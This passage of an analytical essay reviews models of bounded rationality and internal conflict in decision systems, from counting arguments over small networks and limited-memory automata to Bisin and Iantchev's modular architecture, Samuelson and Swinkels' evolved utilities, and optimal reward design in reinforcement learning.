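But regularity does not guarantee that a task is easy. Suppose that every signal is a reason to approach, so that adding one never changes the right answer from approach to avoid. In some of these regular tasks with 20 signals, the animal should approach whenever more than 10 signals are present and avoid whenever fewer than 10 are. Either answer can be right for each of the 184,756 patterns with exactly 10 signals, so there are 2^184,756 such tasks. Networks of 6,000 gates can compute fewer than 2^175,000 functions, so they cannot perform nearly all of these tasks correctly. Regularity lowers the network size that this count can rule out from about 30,000 gates to about 6,000.

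The counting argument does fail if the tasks have more structure. If each signal has a fixed weight and the animal should approach whenever the total exceeds a threshold, there are fewer than 2^400 different tasks with 20 signals, too few for the argument to rule out even a 30-gate network. The conclusion therefore depends on how many different tasks animals could face in nature. That is an empirical question, and settling it would take field studies of what animals have to decide.

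*When prediction fails*, a paper on stress and computational complexity, argues that many if not most biological and cognitive problems in complex, changing environments are intractable, meaning roughly that the work needed to solve them grows extremely fast with their size. But it points out that a problem can be intractable in general and still manageable for a restricted class of inputs, and an animal may only ever meet inputs from such a class. A brain also has to perform many tasks with the same components. An animal with 20 gates that uses 17 of them to compare food with danger has three left for mating, navigation and everything else.

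Evolution may also never find the best possible network, as in Ely's model of kludges. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories in which evolution has equipped minds to avoid intractable problems, and proves that in each one the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve is itself intractable. An animal with a worse network than the best possible one would still make mistakes, since any network that computed the task perfectly would be a best one. But its mistakes might be different from the optimal network's, and more harmful.

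### Too little memory instead of too few gates

In the circuit model, all the signals arrive at once. But many decisions depend on evidence that arrives over time, and for these the scarce resource may be memory. A common model of limited memory is the finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of N states and moves between them in response to signals. Its current state is its only record of the past.

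A five-state machine with fixed rules must make mistakes even on a natural task like weighing evidence, where it judges whether it has received more signals of safety or of danger. Consider six histories that contain 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 signals of safety and none of danger. With only five states, the machine must be in the same state after two of these histories. Call their numbers of signals i and j, where j is at least i + 2. If i + 1 signals of danger now follow, danger is ahead in the shorter history and safety is ahead in the longer one. The machine gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A machine with more states can handle longer histories, but any fixed number of states will eventually be too few if the evidence can continue without limit. This proof doesn't depend on random tasks, so the objection about which tasks nature sets has less force here than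 against the circuit count.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe the economist Andrea Wilson's optimal N-state machine for a problem of this type. The world is either good or bad and never changes. At each step the machine receives one of several signals, whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. The process then ends with a small probability η, and the machine must make a single decision whose payoff also depends on that state. An observer with unlimited memory would count every signal, but Wilson's machine ignores all but two, the strongest signal for each state of the world. The machine's states form a line from 0, which favours "good", to N − 1, which favours "bad". A strong signal moves the machine towards the corresponding end, but only with some probability, and once it reaches an end state it is very unlikely to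 leave.

This machine can show *belief polarisation*, in which the same evidence leads two observers to opposite conclusions. Suppose that the world is bad and that two five-state machines start in states 1 and 2. The early signals favour "good", so the machines move to states 0 and 1. When the evidence turns towards "bad", the machine in state 1 moves to state 4 and decides correctly, but the other stays in state 0 and decides as if the world were good. (The paper swaps the two decisions at the end of this example, evidently by mistake.) The same mechanism gives early evidence too much weight, whereas the order of the signals would make no difference to an unlimited observer.

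Not all of this machine's errors are systematic mistakes in Livnat and Pippenger's sense. The signals are unreliable, so even an unlimited observer would sometimes decide wrongly. Only the errors that come from losing track of the evidence are due to the machine's limited number of states. Because the machine moves at random, it may also decide differently when the same signals recur, so it repeats a tendency to err rather than each particular mistake. Randomness is useful here, although it was useless for a network that makes a single decision. If the machine leaves its end state after only about one in a hundred contrary signals, it needs a lot of contrary evidence to change its verdict but no extra states to count that evidence.

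Halpern and colleagues derive similar biases from a model in which computation is unlimited but lowers the payoff. A person must guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from signals that are each correct with probability ρ, which is greater than a half. A correct guess earns 1, and each signal the person reads lowers the payoff by c. For example, if ρ is 0.7 and c is 0.03, the best policy is to stop reading as soon as one answer is two signals ahead. This earns 0.741 on average, compared with 0.670 for stopping at a lead of one and 0.735 for a lead of three. Suppose two people follow this policy, but one has already seen a signal for 0 and the other a signal for 1. Both are then offered the sequence 0, 1, 1. The first person reads the 0, reaches a lead of two, and guesses 0. The second reads all three signals, reaches a lead of two for 1, and guesses 1, so they disagree even though both followed the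 best policy.

These biases depend on the environment as well as on the memory limit. Halpern and colleagues also study a world that occasionally switches between good and bad, and point out that states that are hard to leave are a disadvantage there because the machine must detect the change. The machine repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and gives no signal, and a risky one, which earns 1 in a good world and loses 1 in a bad one. They could not find the best N-state machine for this problem, but they found a family of simple machines whose payoff approaches the theoretical maximum as N grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough. A few extra states can recover most of the payoff lost to limited memory. In one simulation, a two-state machine earned more than 0.15 per round and a five-state machine more than 0.4, while a player who always knew whether the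 world was good or bad could expect 0.5.

The economist Yuval Salant has built automata that choose among many options. According to Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions*, some of them make the same mistakes as people. This makes it more plausible that human biases come from limited mental resources in general rather than from a peculiarity of human brains. But the resemblance cannot show that people are using the best automaton available to them.

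### Inevitable mistakes without inevitable conflict

None of these machines needs conflicting agents to make mistakes. The clearest case is a single gate with three yes-or-no signals. One gate can compute only 38 of the 256 possible tasks with three signals, so the best one-gate network makes systematic mistakes on the other 218, even though it has no second part for the gate to conflict with. With 10 signals, one gate can compute only 472 of the 2^1,024 possible tasks, so it makes systematic mistakes on almost all of them.

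The same is true of Wilson's automaton, which is in only one state at a time. Its responses to "good" and "bad" signals both serve a single judgement about the world, even though we could describe them as two parts that push it in opposite directions. An animal's separate receptors for heat and cold work together in the same way. Conflict can also exist without mistakes, as in the approach-or-avoid animal.

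So the 2008 theorem does not make the 2006 result more general. To show that an optimal system contains conflicting agents on almost all tasks, Livnat and Pippenger would have to prove that, for almost every task, the best divided network comes closer to the right answers than any undivided network. Counting all the small networks together cannot establish this, because the count limits divided and undivided networks alike. A proof might instead show that only divided networks can compute most of the functions that small networks can compute, in which case the network closest to a random task would probably be divided. That would require a definition of an agent precise enough to apply to any wiring of gates, and it is far from obvious that most wirings have parts that pursue goals.

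No later theorem appears to fill this gap, and later work has mostly given further reasons to expect mistakes. Glimcher (2022) argues that neural precision takes metabolic energy, so an efficient brain will make some inconsistent choices. He attributes many of these to divisive normalisation, in which the brain scales its response to each option by its response to all of them. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* argues, without proving a theorem, that neural networks which evolved for perception and movement will almost inevitably depart from logic and probability. Neither argument requires the brain to have parts with their own goals.

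Systematic errors could persist even without a shortage of computing power. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic errors and the theory of natural selection*, shows that when inheritance is sexual, a second-best adaptation can be evolutionarily stable. A biologist who sees an animal make a predictable error therefore can't infer that its brain is the best possible within some limit. Livnat and Pippenger conclude only that violations of rationality are consistent with natural selection.

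Some patterns of choice do look more like the work of several agents than others. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on incomplete preferences, discusses someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference means assigning equal utility, no single utility function fits this pattern, because pepperoni and mushroom would both have to equal anchovy. A committee of two that acts only when both members agree would fit it if one member ranked pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last, while the other ranked anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom last. But a simple list of which swaps to accept would produce the same choices without a committee. The counting argument also gives no reason to expect this pattern, since it shows that a small network will make mistakes but not which ones.

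## Modular and unitary decision systems under harmful mutations

Bisin and Iantchev directly compare divided systems with undivided ones, which the counting argument could not do. They wire the same three modules in two ways and ask which kind of animal leaves more descendants when harmful mutations keep damaging the wiring. Their paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. The *Working Papers* page on Bisin's website still lists it as a 2010 draft, and his *All Publications* lists no later version. Referees may therefore never have checked its results, and some of its figures are miscalculated.

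### Two ways to connect three modules

In the unitary architecture, every module has direct connections to the other two, and all three produce one recommendation together. In the modular architecture, two advisory modules have no direct connection to each other, so each produces its own recommendation. A motivational module receives both. It also has a reference action of its own, but it cannot carry that action out. It can only execute one of the two recommendations, and it picks the one closer to its reference:

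a_MH(s) = argmin over a in {a_A(s), a_B(s)} of w(a, a_M(s)).

Here, s is the state of the environment, a_A and a_B are the actions recommended by advisers A and B, a_M is the motivational module's reference action, and w is the distance between two actions. Argmin is like argmax but picks the option that gives the smallest value.

Without mutations, both architectures take the best action. With mutations, the modular system still takes it if both advisers recommend it, whatever the motivational module's reference is. If only one adviser recommends it, the system takes it provided that this recommendation is at least as close to the reference as the other adviser's.

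If there are only two possible actions, the rule amounts to a majority vote among the three modules. The advisers' action wins when they agree, and the motivational module breaks the tie when they disagree. Engineers use votes among three copies of a component for a similar purpose, to keep a machine working when one copy fails.

### One mutation in each system

A mutation changes the strength of connections in one module, which shifts that module's action. In each period, a system acquires a new harmful mutation with probability q, and an old one reverses with probability r. r is no larger than q because there are many more ways to damage a design than to repair it. Both probabilities are so small that Bisin and Iantchev ignore the chance of two mutations in the same period. Offspring inherit their parents' mutations, and an animal dies without offspring if its total number of mutations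 across all modules exceeds a fixed limit.

Suppose the best response to a hawk is to hide for 10 minutes, and a mutation raises one module's hiding time to 12 minutes. The table shows what happens to an animal with up to two such mutations. A mutation is *influential* if it changes what the animal does.

| Mutated modules | Adviser A | Adviser B | Motivational module | Modular animal hides for | Influential mutations, modular | Influential mutations, unitary |
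|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Motivational | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| A and motivational | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

In the unitary system, a single mutation in adviser A alters the joint recommendation, because every module contributes to it, and the animal does the wrong thing. In the modular system, the mutated adviser A recommends 12 minutes, adviser B still recommends 10, and the motivational module picks 10 because that matches its reference. Adviser A can go on recommending 12 minutes for many generations without affecting behaviour.

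If m_A, m_B and m_M are the numbers of mutations in the three modules, the unitary system has m_A + m_B + m_M influential mutations. The number of influential mutations in the modular system is never more than the largest of the three.

### Growth in a stable environment

Bisin and Iantchev judge an architecture by how fast a population that has it grows. They sort the population by age and by the distribution of mutations over the modules, and list the number of animals of each type in a vector N_t. The next period's numbers are

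N_(t+1) = A N_t,

where each entry of the matrix A multiplies a probability of mutating, or of not mutating, by a number of offspring or a chance of survival. In the long run, such a population multiplies by the same factor every period, whatever mix of types it started with. This growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, as *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* explains for populations of replicating genotypes.

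In Proposition 1, Bisin and Iantchev prove that the modular population has a strictly higher growth factor in a stable environment, even if modular animals use as much energy as unitary ones. Mutations occur with the same probabilities in both populations, so the two matrices differ only in survival and offspring. A modular animal with any mutations has fewer influential ones than a unitary animal with the same mutations, so it survives and reproduces better. Every entry of the modular matrix is therefore at least as large as its unitary counterpart, and some are larger. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the modular matrix then has a larger dominant eigenvalue, which is the population's growth factor.

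The proof is sound under these assumptions, but the advantage is small. Suppose animals live for one period and an animal without mutations has g offspring. In the unitary population, a share 1 − q of those offspring have no mutations, so the growth factor is at least g(1 − q). Without an energy saving, the modular population's growth factor is at most g, which is at most 1/(1 − q) times that of the unitary population. With q at 0.0001, the value Bisin and Iantchev use in a numerical example, a modular population that started at the same size as a unitary one would need at least 6,900 generations to become twice as large as it.

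In a small population, chance can outweigh such an advantage. According to *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, selection can concentrate a population on robust genotypes only if population size × number of genes × mutation rate is much greater than 1. If q is the number of genes times the mutation rate, the population in the example must be much larger than 10,000 animals. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* reports a similar dependence on population size for proteins.

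### Conflict as a harmless by-product

A modular animal's modules come to disagree because mutations that don't change its behaviour can accumulate. This happens even if the environment never changes and the animal can observe it perfectly, whereas a model by Samuelson and Swinkels requires imperfect observation. Bisin and Iantchev give a numerical example in which 63% of the animals have modules with different reference actions, but only about one animal in a thousand behaves differently from the rest.

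The figure of 63% is too high. Bisin and Iantchev calculate it from the left eigenvector of the matrix, which measures how much each type contributes to future generations. The right eigenvector gives the long-run mix of types, as *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* describes for populations of RNA sequences. Recalculating the example with it gives about 47%. This includes animals whose advisers agree with each other but not with the motivational module. The advisers disagree with each other in only about 31%.

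The disagreement does not benefit the animals that have it. An animal with a mutated adviser behaves the same as one without mutations, but its descendants are closer to the point where a further mutation does harm. The advantage of the modular architecture comes from having a spare adviser, and the spare would be just as useful if mutations never made the advisers disagree until one was needed as a replacement.

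It is also doubtful that a mutated module is an agent with its own goal. Before any mutations occur, all three modules recommend the same action. A mutation gives one of them a faulty recommendation, which it repeats whatever the other modules do. It behaves more like the food part that always pushes with the same strength than like one that seeks food by whatever means it can.

Bisin and Iantchev nevertheless interpret their results as support for economic models of several selves. They show that the modular architecture can approximate Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 model of a planner and a doer. The two advisers represent different levels of self-control, and the motivational module's reference is the planner's ideal. For example, if the planner would ideally spend 50 out of an income of 100, and the advisers recommend 45 and 70, the person spends 45, which is closer to the ideal. But this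 mapping gives the modules different aims from the start. If the modules began with the same aim, there would be no reason to expect random mutations to make one patient and another impatient.

### When the environment changes

Bisin and Iantchev then let the environment switch at random between two similar states, s and s′. They define an architecture's precision as 1/δ, where δ is the smallest difference between states that it can respond to with different actions. The unitary system is precise enough to adjust to the switch, but the modular system isn't, so it keeps taking the action that suits s. In s′, this multiplies its number of offspring and its chance of survival by a factor φ between 0 and 1, which is lower for less precise systems. But the modular system uses less energy, so it has more offspring than a unitary system that behaves equally well.

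In Proposition 2, they prove that the modular population still grows faster if its precision is above a critical value, and that the unitary population grows faster if the modular system is imprecise enough. They set the critical value so that a modular animal does at least as well as a unitary one even in s′, for every age and every pattern of mutations. This includes animals with no mutations, which gain nothing from robustness to mutation, so the energy saving alone must make up for taking the wrong action. If the saving raises the number of offspring by 5%, φ must be at least 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Without a saving, this proof allows no loss from imprecision.

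This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the modular animals also save energy while the environment is in s. Ignoring the small effect of mutations, if animals live for one period and meet the two states equally often, the modular population grows faster whenever φ is above 1/1.05², or about 0.907. It is also odd that φ depends on precision, because the difference between s and s′ is fixed. An animal that misses this difference should lose the same amount even if it would also have missed a much larger one.

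### Conflict as a hedge

In Proposition 3, Bisin and Iantchev argue that conflict has positive value in a changing environment. Some mutations are now beneficial because they move the animal towards the action that suits s′. They conclude that a non-trivial share of the population will have advisers with conflicting models of the best behaviour, and that at any time some animals will be taking the wrong action for the current state. They see this variety as diversification against changes the animals cannot detect.

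Diversification can help when the same change affects a whole population. Suppose an animal has 2 offspring in a year that suits its behaviour and 0.2 in a year that doesn't, and the two kinds of year alternate. A lineage that always behaves the same way multiplies by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 every two years and dies out. A lineage that splits evenly between the two behaviours every year multiplies by (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 each year, or 1.21 every two years.

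This works only if parents keep producing offspring of both types. In the model, offspring behave like their parents except after a rare mutation. A population with both types is therefore essentially two separate lineages, and if each shrinks to 0.4 times its size every two years, so does the whole population.

The proof of Proposition 3 does not deal with this problem. Its argument is that each type grows when the environment suits it, so no type can take over completely while the environment keeps changing. But over many generations, the type with the largest product of yearly growth factors outgrows the others, and only new mutations keep the others from dying out.

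In the numerical example, a population does not benefit from containing several types either. The environment alternates between s and s′ every generation, and animals take one of three actions: the best action for s, the best action for s′, or a compromise. The best action for the current state yields 1.03 offspring. The compromise yields 0.98 times as many in either state, and the action that suits the other state yields 0.98² times as many. Over two generations, each action therefore yields 0.98² × 1.03², or about 1.02, so no type has an advantage.

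Conflict becomes more common in this example. Bisin and Iantchev report that it affects 78% of the animals, though the right eigenvector gives roughly two-thirds. But it spreads because selection no longer removes the mutations that change behaviour. If the environment spent six generations out of ten in s, then every ten generations the animals that always took the best action for s would gain about 4% in number relative to those that compromised, and much of the variety would disappear.

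Bisin and Iantchev also mention a more convincing benefit, that conflict can reduce the number of mutations a population needs to adapt. In the example, an animal without mutations is three mutations away from taking the best action for s′. If one adviser already recommends that action, a single mutation in the motivational module is enough. While conditions stay the same, the conflicting advice does the animal no harm. This would help most if changes were rare and lasting. If the environment switched every generation, it would usually have switched back before the new behaviour could spread.

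### Assumptions about mutation

Proposition 1 depends heavily on the assumption that every mutation changes what the unitary system does. In Bisin and Iantchev's diagrams, deleting a single connection turns the unitary network into the modular one, and it is unclear why adding that connection back should make every mutation have an effect. Systems can tolerate damage without separate modules that vote. Proteins, for example, tolerate mutations well enough that very different sequences fold into similar structures. If mutations in the unitary system often had no effect, the modular system would have a smaller advantage, or none.

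A more general reason to expect modules to make a system robust is that the effects of disturbing one element often stay within its module (*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*). However, selection in a stable environment does not necessarily produce modules. In the gene network simulations in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modularity increased when selection favoured an additional pattern of gene activity, but not when it favoured only one. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, describe earlier work in which modularity evolved because connections were costly, or because goals changed over time but shared the same subgoals. These findings do not contradict Proposition 1, which compares two finished architectures and does not address how either evolves.

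Another assumption is that each mutation affects only one module. Bisin and Iantchev support this with evidence that gene activity differs between regions of the mouse brain, and that synaesthesia, a heritable condition in which people may see letters as coloured, involves extra connections only in certain regions. But parts with different functions can depend on the same genes. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* notes that different organs are not encoded by different parts of the genome. If the same genes build both advisers, one mutation could make both recommend 12 minutes, and the spare adviser would give no protection.

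The comparison also gives both systems three modules, but an animal could manage with only one adviser, since either adviser can find the best action by itself. If mutations are equally likely in each module, this animal's rate of harmful mutations would be only q/3. By the same reasoning as before, the modular population's growth factor could exceed that of the simpler animals by at most about q/3, or one part in 30,000 in the numerical example. The two extra modules would have to use almost no energy to be worth having. If energy is scarce, the best design may therefore be a single adviser, without internal conflict.

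The scarce resource in Proposition 1 is accurate copying from one generation to the next, not computation. If q were zero and the two architectures used the same energy, they would do equally well in a stable environment, no matter how few neurons the animals had.

### Mating, energy and precision

To avoid the complications of sexual reproduction, Bisin and Iantchev assume that animals mate with others of the same type. This is an assumption about inheritance and has nothing to do with what a brain can compute. In an appendix, they allow random mating, but each offspring still inherits its whole decision system from one parent. They prove that their results hold near a steady state if, for every age, pattern of mutations and environment,

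f × (offspring of a modular animal) > (offspring of a unitary animal),

where f is the share of modular males without mutations. For animals without mutations, this means that a modular animal must have more than 1/f times as many offspring as a unitary one. If half the modular males have no mutations, it must have more than twice as many. Without an energy saving, the condition can never hold, so this proof does not extend that part of Proposition 1 to random mating.

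The modular architecture might still do better under random mating, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* describes two studies in which sexual reproduction unexpectedly made evolving computational systems more robust to mutation. It also suggests that selection for robustness may be weaker in larger genomes, where a mutation that makes one part more robust may help less.

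Energy counts as a resource limit for bounded optimality. Bisin and Iantchev cite an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for over three-quarters of the brain's energy use, so a network with fewer connections between modules should use less. Saving energy is a reason to leave the two advisers unconnected, but it does not require them to disagree, because an animal whose advisers always made the same recommendation would save just as much.

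Precision is the model's only direct limit on computation. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary system can respond to smaller differences in the environment than the modular system can, because a network with more connections can transform its inputs in more ways. The modular system therefore does better in a changing environment only when its other advantages outweigh its lower precision.

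## Why a limited agent can do better with a goal that differs from its designer's

In Bisin and Iantchev's model, a brain's modules come to recommend different actions only because mutations damage them. But even an undamaged brain may need a goal other than fitness if it processes information imperfectly. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people care about things like steak for their own sake. Natural selection favours reproduction, so people could in principle want only surviving descendants and eat whatever they calculate will help.

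### A taste that corrects bad estimates

In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival for long enough to reproduce, with probability p. Rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but it receives a noisy signal of each and turns the signals into estimates, p′ and q′, by a single rule. It then maximises its expected utility. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, while the act of accepting adds y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts if

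y + p′ − q′ > 0.

If y is 0, the agent cares only about success, which is the whole's objective here. A positive y is a liking for the option itself. Samuelson and Swinkels treat evolution as a designer, in the sense that they look for the y that makes success most likely. They assume that the true advantage of accepting never falls, on average, as the estimated advantage rises. The best y then satisfies

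E[p − q | p′ − q′ = −y] = 0,

where E stands for the average over all cases that meet the condition after the bar. An agent with this y is undecided exactly when the two options are equally good on average. If accepting were still better at that point, a slightly stronger liking would lead to more successes.

An agent therefore does best by caring about success alone only if its options are equally good, on average, whenever it estimates them to be equal. Perfect information processing guarantees this, but imperfect processing almost never does. Only errors in close decisions matter, because a small change in y doesn't affect other decisions.

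In an invented example that uses values instead of probabilities, an animal estimates that eating a fruit is worth 10 and leaving it is worth 0. Over evolutionary history, such fruit has been worth 4 on average. The true value varies from fruit to fruit, and the noise in the animal's estimate has the same variance as the true values. The best estimate is then halfway between the animal's own estimate and the historical average, at (10 + 4)/2 = 7. An animal that doesn't correct its own estimate can make the same choices if it has a built-in liking of 4 for the fruit. It acts on 10 + 4 = 14, which is twice the best estimate and so always has the same sign.

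At a reading of 10, the animal eats the fruit with or without the liking. The liking changes its choice only for readings between −4 and 0. At −2, the best estimate of the fruit's true value is (−2 + 4)/2 = 1, so the animal should eat it, but without the liking it would not. If the true values and the noise both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 4, an animal without the liking gains an average of 3.92 per fruit it finds, less than the 4 it would gain by eating every fruit. With the liking it gains 4.10, and an animal that knew each fruit's true value would gain 4.33.

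The best liking is stronger when the readings are noisier. If the noise had three times the variance of the true values, the best liking would be 12 instead of 4. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't stop themselves from blinking for more than a few seconds. A person is unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

An animal that corrected its reading from 10 to 7 before acting would need no liking, and adding one would count the historical average twice. The result therefore requires something to prevent the correction. In the model, the agent can't make it because it must use the same rule for every signal, however reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by comparing two ways to get people to eat carrots. Small inherited differences can easily make some people like carrots more than others, and selection can then favour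 the best degree of liking. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object that the agent's estimates in the model depend only on what it currently perceives, although evolution would surely use memory. Memory would reduce the errors, but a liking is still useful as long as some error remains in close decisions. When they simulated the model with agents that reproduced and mutated on a grid, likings did evolve to fill the gap between estimated and true chances. They also dispute the claim, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that likings are unrelated to how much an action contributes to fitness. But the correlations in Korb and Brumley's simulations were tiny, about 0.012 in either direction. Samuelson and Swinkels also don't seem to hold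 this view, since they expect options with a high average value to have a high utility.

Even an agent that reasons perfectly can do better by valuing certain actions for their own sake, as well as fitness, if it lacks information. In a preliminary paper, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) study an agent that draws the right conclusions from what it observes but knows nothing of what happened to its ancestors. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding a term for the action itself to the agent's utility function, alongside fitness, leads it to the best choice given both sources of information. Suppose the agent must choose an amount x as close as possible to an unknown ideal, and its fitness falls with the square of its distance from that ideal. Its own evidence points to 10, and equally precise evidence from evolutionary history points to 4. If its utility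 is its fitness minus (x − 4)², it chooses 7, which is the best choice given both pieces of evidence.

### How temptation can be useful

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that how strongly a person should want a steak may depend on whether it is at the end of a hunt or ready to eat. A hunter can learn a lot about the dangers of a particular hunt. It is harder to judge whether a meal is worth eating, because a famine may follow even a long run of good years. So a person's own estimates should count for more in the decision to hunt than in the decision to eat. If evolution can't produce a separate taste for each situation, it can use a cue such as the smell of the steak. In the model, turning down a steak in plain sight adds a utility of z, which is negative if refusing hurts. The push towards accepting is then y for the hunt and y − z for the steak that is ready to eat.

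In one example, rejecting the steak leads to success half the time, but the agent's estimate of this chance is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows exactly the chance of success from accepting, which is between 1/8 and 1 for a hunt and between 3/8 and 3/4 for a steak on the table. Both average 9/16. The best push is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the table, so z is −1/4. The push is stronger at the table because the true chance varies less there, which makes the agent's knowledge of it less useful.

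The benefit in this example is small. If the agent meets the two situations equally often, it succeeds 57.3% of the time without any liking and 58.1% of the time with the best single liking (about 0.27). Adding the penalty for refusal raises the success rate to 58.4%.

The same numbers can produce a familiar kind of temptation. Suppose a diner estimates that his chance of success is 0.7 after a salad and 0.5 after a steak. At home, with a steak hidden in the freezer, the salad has a utility of 0.7 and the steak 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so he eats the salad. In a steakhouse, the penalty lowers the utility of the salad to 0.45, so he eats the steak. If he plans ahead, he will stay at home. If he instead put the chance of success after a salad at 0.95, he would resist the steak even in the steakhouse, but his utility there would be only 0.70, so he would still have a reason to avoid the place.

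Samuelson and Swinkels call this internal conflict, and they say it need not be an evolutionary error or a remnant of a past environment. However, they derive the best y and z for an agent that can't choose its situation. The diner who stays at home escapes a penalty meant to correct his judgement, so the best penalty might be different for people who can foresee temptation and avoid it.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that people who anticipate changes in their future utility may make worse choices over time. Evolution can reduce this problem by separating the utility that drives a choice from the utility the person experiences afterwards.

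### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and designers usually reward exactly what they want the program to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether another reward might work better. Suppose that F(h) is the designer's score for the program's whole history h. The optimal reward function is

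r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where E is the average over the environments that the program might face and over the histories that result when it learns from reward r. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, except that the designer chooses only the goal and leaves the rest of the program as it is. The candidates include the reward that copies F, so r* can't do worse than that one. It can do better only if the program has some limitation.

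One of their experiments shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, with walls that make each row a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm unless they are on the same square, and its score is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. It plans its moves with a model of the grid that it learns from experience. But the model makes predictions only from the bird's current observation, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has already searched.

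The experimenters searched for the best weighted sum of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. They then averaged the scores over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
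| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before, so it usually got stuck. The novelty reward made the bird search the corridors systematically. Novelty is a *proxy goal* here, an objective that differs from the whole's objective but serves it on average.

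Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that could remember which corridors it had searched. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the best proxy goal ate about 65% as many worms as the bird with the better memory. So a proxy goal can make up for much of a limitation, but not necessarily all of it.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, so the novelty reward didn't help. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, so it did best with a reward only for eating. With planning depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Conflict in the approach-or-avoid example likewise helped only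 when the amount of room was in a middle range. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's.

These experiments are now old, and most used tiny artificial worlds in which researchers could test many rewards by simulation. Later work examines how to suit a reward to a limited learner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an agent whose behaviour is partly random, and proves that the designer loses little if the reward makes the best behaviour much more attractive than any alternative. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adjusts the reward as the learner improves. In one worked case, the reward penalises only the worst action at first, then also the second-worst once the learner has stopped taking the worst, so the best proxy goal can change during learning.

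Other researchers have studied the danger of proxy goals. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a reward that works in the situations its designer considered can lead to bad behaviour in new ones. They propose that the agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models an agent with a proxy reward, but its designer uses a proxy because the real preferences are too complex to specify. These papers are compatible with Singh and colleagues' result, because their reward is optimal only for a particular set of environments. If cats began to hide in the empty corridors, for example, the bird's taste for novelty could kill it.

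### When proxy goals oppose each other

These models show that a limited agent can serve its designer's goal better by pursuing a different one. Each model has only one agent, so they do not show that the best system contains agents in conflict. The diner's liking for steak and his concern for success are terms in a single utility function. The difference between his goals and reproductive success isn't a conflict within his brain either, because evolution isn't part of it.

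Two terms in a single reward can still favor conflicting behavior. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent had to open boxes to get food. A reward for opening boxes helped it learn where the boxes were and how to reach them, but some rewards led it to keep both boxes open even more often and eat less. The best reward balanced opening boxes with eating, and a single learner pursued the total of the two terms.

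Suppose instead that one part of a brain acts on the animal's reading of the fruit and another holds the built-in liking. At a reading of −2, the first part pushes the animal to leave the fruit and the second pushes it to eat. The liking reflects past evidence, so the two parts may disagree only about facts, in which case pooling their evidence would resolve the conflict.

But a liking or a fear may not respond to evidence in this way. Samuelson and Swinkels note that most people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. In their example, a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the rest no warning, so people who wrongly think it safe will keep returning until they die. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 but makes the others ill, so they learn to avoid it. A stubborn fear is more useful for the swamp, even though visiting it once is less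 dangerous than eating the mushroom once. A part of the brain with such a fear would keep opposing a part that had good evidence of safety, so it would behave as if it had its own goal.

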